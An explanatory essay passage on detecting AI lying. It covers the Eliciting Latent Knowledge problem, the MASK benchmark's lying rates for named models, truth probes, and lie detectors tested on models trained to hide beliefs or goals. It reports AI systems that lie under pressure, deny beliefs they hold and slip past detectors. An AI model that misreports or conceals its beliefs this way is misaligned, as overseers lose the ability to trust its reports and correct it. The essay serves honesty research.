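Only the cases in the two middle rows distinguish the candidates. These cases may be rare in ordinary use, so a researcher would have to create them. She should then alter the state and check that the system's advice about umbrellas changes too.

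An internal state that follows the rain gauge might represent the gauge's reading rather than the rain. To test this, a researcher could jam the gauge at "wet" on a dry day and let the system see the street through a camera. If the state stays on, it probably tracks the reading. If it switches off when the camera shows a dry street, and also when a neighbour writes that her washing has dried outside, it more likely tracks the rain. The same reasoning applied to the feature that responded to both *llueve* and dripping umbrellas.

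## Telling a false report from a false internal model

Suppose a researcher has shown that one of the warehouse system's states tracks whether shelf 12 is empty. A manager who asks about the shelf sees only the system's answer, not that state. The answer can be false because the state is wrong or because the answer doesn't match the state. If the shelf is empty, there are four possibilities.

| Case | Internal state | Report | Report matches state? | State matches world? | Report true? |
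|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest and right | empty | "empty" | yes | yes | yes |
| honest mistake | stocked | "stocked" | yes | no | no |
| misreport | empty | "stocked" | no | yes | no |
| accidental truth | stocked | "empty" | no | no | yes |

A misreport is a lie if the system means to mislead the manager, but it could also come from a fault in how the system produces sentences. An accidental truth can occur if the system has learned to report full shelves as empty because this gets them more stock. If a thief empties shelf 12 and the system fails to detect it, the system may report the shelf as empty while still representing it as full, and the report will be true.

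The manager needs to know which case he is in because the repairs differ. A better shelf scanner would correct the honest mistake but not the misreport. Checking the system's answers against the shelves won't tell him. Let *a* be the proportion of questions on which the system's state is right, and *h* the proportion on which its report matches its state. If the two kinds of error are independent, then for yes-or-no questions

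proportion of true reports = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

Swapping *a* and *h* leaves the result unchanged. A system that is right about 95% of shelves and reports 70% of its states accurately gives true answers 68% of the time, as does a system that is right about 70% of shelves and reports 95% of its states accurately.

### Two reporters with the same score

An obvious remedy, training the system on questions whose answers people have checked, might not produce honest answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A component called the predictor takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then chooses actions that lead to footage people approve of. Some plans might let a robber take the diamond and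 put a fake screen in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor may have to represent the screen to predict the footage correctly, for instance if the screen later rips.

Engineers could add a reporter, which reads the predictor's states and answers questions such as "is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* finds the states that stand for the diamond's location and puts them into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

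| What happens | Predictor's model | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no theft | present | present | present | present |
| obvious theft | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| hidden theft | gone | present | gone | present |

If the training data contain no hidden thefts, the two reporters give the same answer to every training question, so their total errors are equal and training does not favour the translator. If the data include a few hidden thefts that people labelled "present", training would favour the simulator. With 990 correct labels and 10 such thefts, the translator would match 990 labels and the simulator all 1,000.

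Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work however the predictor reasons. They propose a method, try to describe a predictor that would defeat it, and then improve the method. For example, a person could plan a theft and label the footage. She knows which trick she used, so her labels would be right even when a viewer would be fooled. But a simulator that imitated a viewer who checks for every trick people know would match her labels too, and would fail only on tricks that no person understands.

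Other AI systems might teach people those tricks, but ordinary training may find them with far less effort than it takes to explain them. People might instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best. That model may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, which is a version of the pointers problem.

Another approach is to penalise features that the human simulator is likely to have.

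| What to penalise | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| complexity | the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | translating from a very large predictor could be more complex still |
| computation | the translator can reuse the predictor's work | the human reasoning needed in training may be cheap to imitate |
| reading states that the predictor computes late | the predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the footage | the predictor may settle what people will believe even earlier |
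| working with many different predictors | the simulator needs only the footage, which any predictor supplies | the simulator could memorise one predictor and give nonsense for the others |
| inconsistency between cases | the simulator treats each case separately | the simulator could learn to look consistent |

The penalty for reading late states fails if, for example, a robber tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if he is sure nobody will notice. Once he has tampered with the camera, the predictor can already work out that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but it may not yet have worked out whether he will take it. The simulator can therefore answer sooner than the translator.

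These counterexamples show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work. Each one describes a predictor that could exist, not one that anyone has found, so they leave open whether real training would produce a simulator. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that some method could work in every case at perhaps 50%.

Christiano and colleagues also have to say when a predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone. They don't define knowledge, but one sign of it they give is that some feature of the computation reliably correlates with the diamond's location and that this correlation improves the predictions. This is an assumption about the second relation, and it resembles Coelho Mollo and Millière's condition. Someone who doubts that predicting footage can give a state content about diamonds could reject this assumption. The direct translator also depends on the first relation, because "diamond" has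 to correspond to something in the predictor's model.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studies this problem experimentally, using language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. This shows that correct information can remain readable inside a model that gives a false output. But the researchers knew all the right answers, so the experiment did not include a case like a theft that fools everyone.

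### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Researchers can also look for misreports without examining a model's internal states. The three-step test in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 scenarios that give a language model a reason to state something false.

1. Put the model under pressure, for example by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood, and record its statement *S*.
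2. Ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with two further related questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, treat them as the model's belief *B*.
3. Compare *S* with *B* to measure honesty, and *B* with the true answer *T* to measure accuracy.

If *S* differs from *B*, the model has lied. Evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies. Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intention to mislead, but they build that intention into the scenarios and don't test for it separately.

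| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 33.6% |

Developers have since replaced these models, but the results show why accuracy is a poor measure of honesty. GPT-4o had accurate beliefs more than twice as often as Llama 2 7B but also lied about twice as often. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Part of the negative correlation arises because small models often have no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out those cases, the correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also ran each scenario ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once.

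Ren and colleagues used another language model to sort the answers, and the final classifications agreed with hand labelling in 86.4% of 150 cases. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside the scenario, whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the benchmark 83.6% of the time.

MASK compares two reports and treats the neutral one as a guide to the internal state, which assumes that the first relation works normally whenever nobody is pressing the model to lie. This is reasonable for a question such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020, which a model has little reason to get wrong on purpose. But a model that hides a goal might deny it even when asked neutrally, and MASK would then classify the denial as honest but mistaken. MASK can detect a difference between *S* and *B* without a theory of the second relation, though its accuracy score assumes that the model's answers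 have their ordinary English truth conditions.

### Truth probes and standards for belief

Catching a model that lies consistently requires evidence of its beliefs beyond what it says. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models' activations contain linear directions that separate true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a baseline that could use only the wording of the statements. Although the two subjects share little vocabulary, probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly classified about 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations, while the baseline correctly classified about 49%.

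A harder test used "larger than" sentences for training and "smaller than" sentences for testing. The baseline got everything wrong, as expected if it had learned which pairs of numbers made the training sentences true. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann similarly found that some earlier, non-linear probes failed on negated versions of the statements they had learned from. A probe that has learned that "Paris" goes with "France" might accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

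In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe what a better probe should find by proposing four standards for calling an internal state a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: the state is usually right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- *Coherence*: if the state marks a sentence as true, it marks the sentence's negation as false.
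- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model uses the state in deciding what to output.

Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of eliciting people's beliefs don't work on language models. An economist can pay someone more for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't collect the money, and money may not motivate it.

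If a researcher required the state to be right about everything, she could never find an honest mistake, so she has to test accuracy on facts the model probably knows and then rely on the probe where it may not. Her labels also come from what people accept as true, so a probe might find a direction for "people accept this" instead of "this is true" and fit the labels just as well, as a human simulator would. Statements that the model gets right and people get wrong would distinguish the two directions, but she can't label those statements correctly.

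### Whether truth probes carry over

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that coherence depends on which layer the researcher probes. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means it always ranks them the wrong way round. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" scored almost perfectly on similar sentences from the fourth layer onwards, but close to 0 on negated sentences in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers they handled both. A failure on negation may therefore mean that the researcher chose too early a layer, not that the model lacks a general state for truth.

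Harder statements caused problems that the choice of layer didn't solve. One task was to judge claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on this task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the task itself. Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of presenting it alone, also changed the direction the probe found. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

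In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B work across different kinds of statement. Probes carried over well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all these kinds of case together did well on each, so a shared direction exists. But without examples of a new kind of lie, a researcher may not find a direction that detects it.

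The shared direction also did badly on the use standard. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues changed activations along truth directions and measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. Most subject-specific directions slightly increased this preference, while the shared direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and the questions all concerned facts, which may have favoured the subject-specific directions.

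In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. If only the false answers come from a conspiracy theorist, a probe can appear to detect falsehood by detecting the character. It is also unclear whether a model playing such a character is lying, because its internal state might match what the character says.

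### Lies that come from training

To test a lie detector properly, a researcher needs a model that she knows is lying. Suppose engineers train a model to say that the sky is green. It might now believe this, or it might produce the words without believing them. It is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

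They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One believed that the user was female. When a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form *allée*. When the user asked directly whether it believed she was male or female, it denied having any information, although its reasoning stated that it knew and should deny it. The translation shows that the model uses the belief for something other than answering questions about it.

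Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, and a language model that reads the written reasoning. They scored each detector by averaging its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. When a prompt told the models to lie, the probes and the classifier typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the lies that came from training, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on these lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the written reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs.

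This circularity is hard to avoid. Anyone who confirms that a model secretly believes something has already detected the lie by some method, so the test leaves out lies that no available method can detect. In terms of the two relations, the test assumes that the written reasoning matches the internal state even though the final answer doesn't.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues corrected how the released code set the threshold and put the detection rate at 73.2%. They also found that, across 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the lies came from prompts.

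A developer might use these detectors before releasing a model. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that a detector can help auditors decide what to investigate, from a strong hope, that it can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding a goal. She asks about the goal, the model denies having it, and a detector that is right about 65% of lies and 65% of honest answers classifies the denial as honest. The chance that the model is hiding the goal falls to

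(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.35.

This may help her decide where to look next, but it is far from the 5% that the strong claim allows. Asking more questions would help only if the detector didn't keep making the same mistake.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some dangerous models. Cooney and colleagues think engineers could probably train a model that has a harmful goal but isn't aware of it. If an auditor asked such a model about the goal, its denial would be an honest mistake, so the detector would correctly raise no alarm. The auditor would have to look for the goal itself, in the model's behaviour or in the states that produce it.
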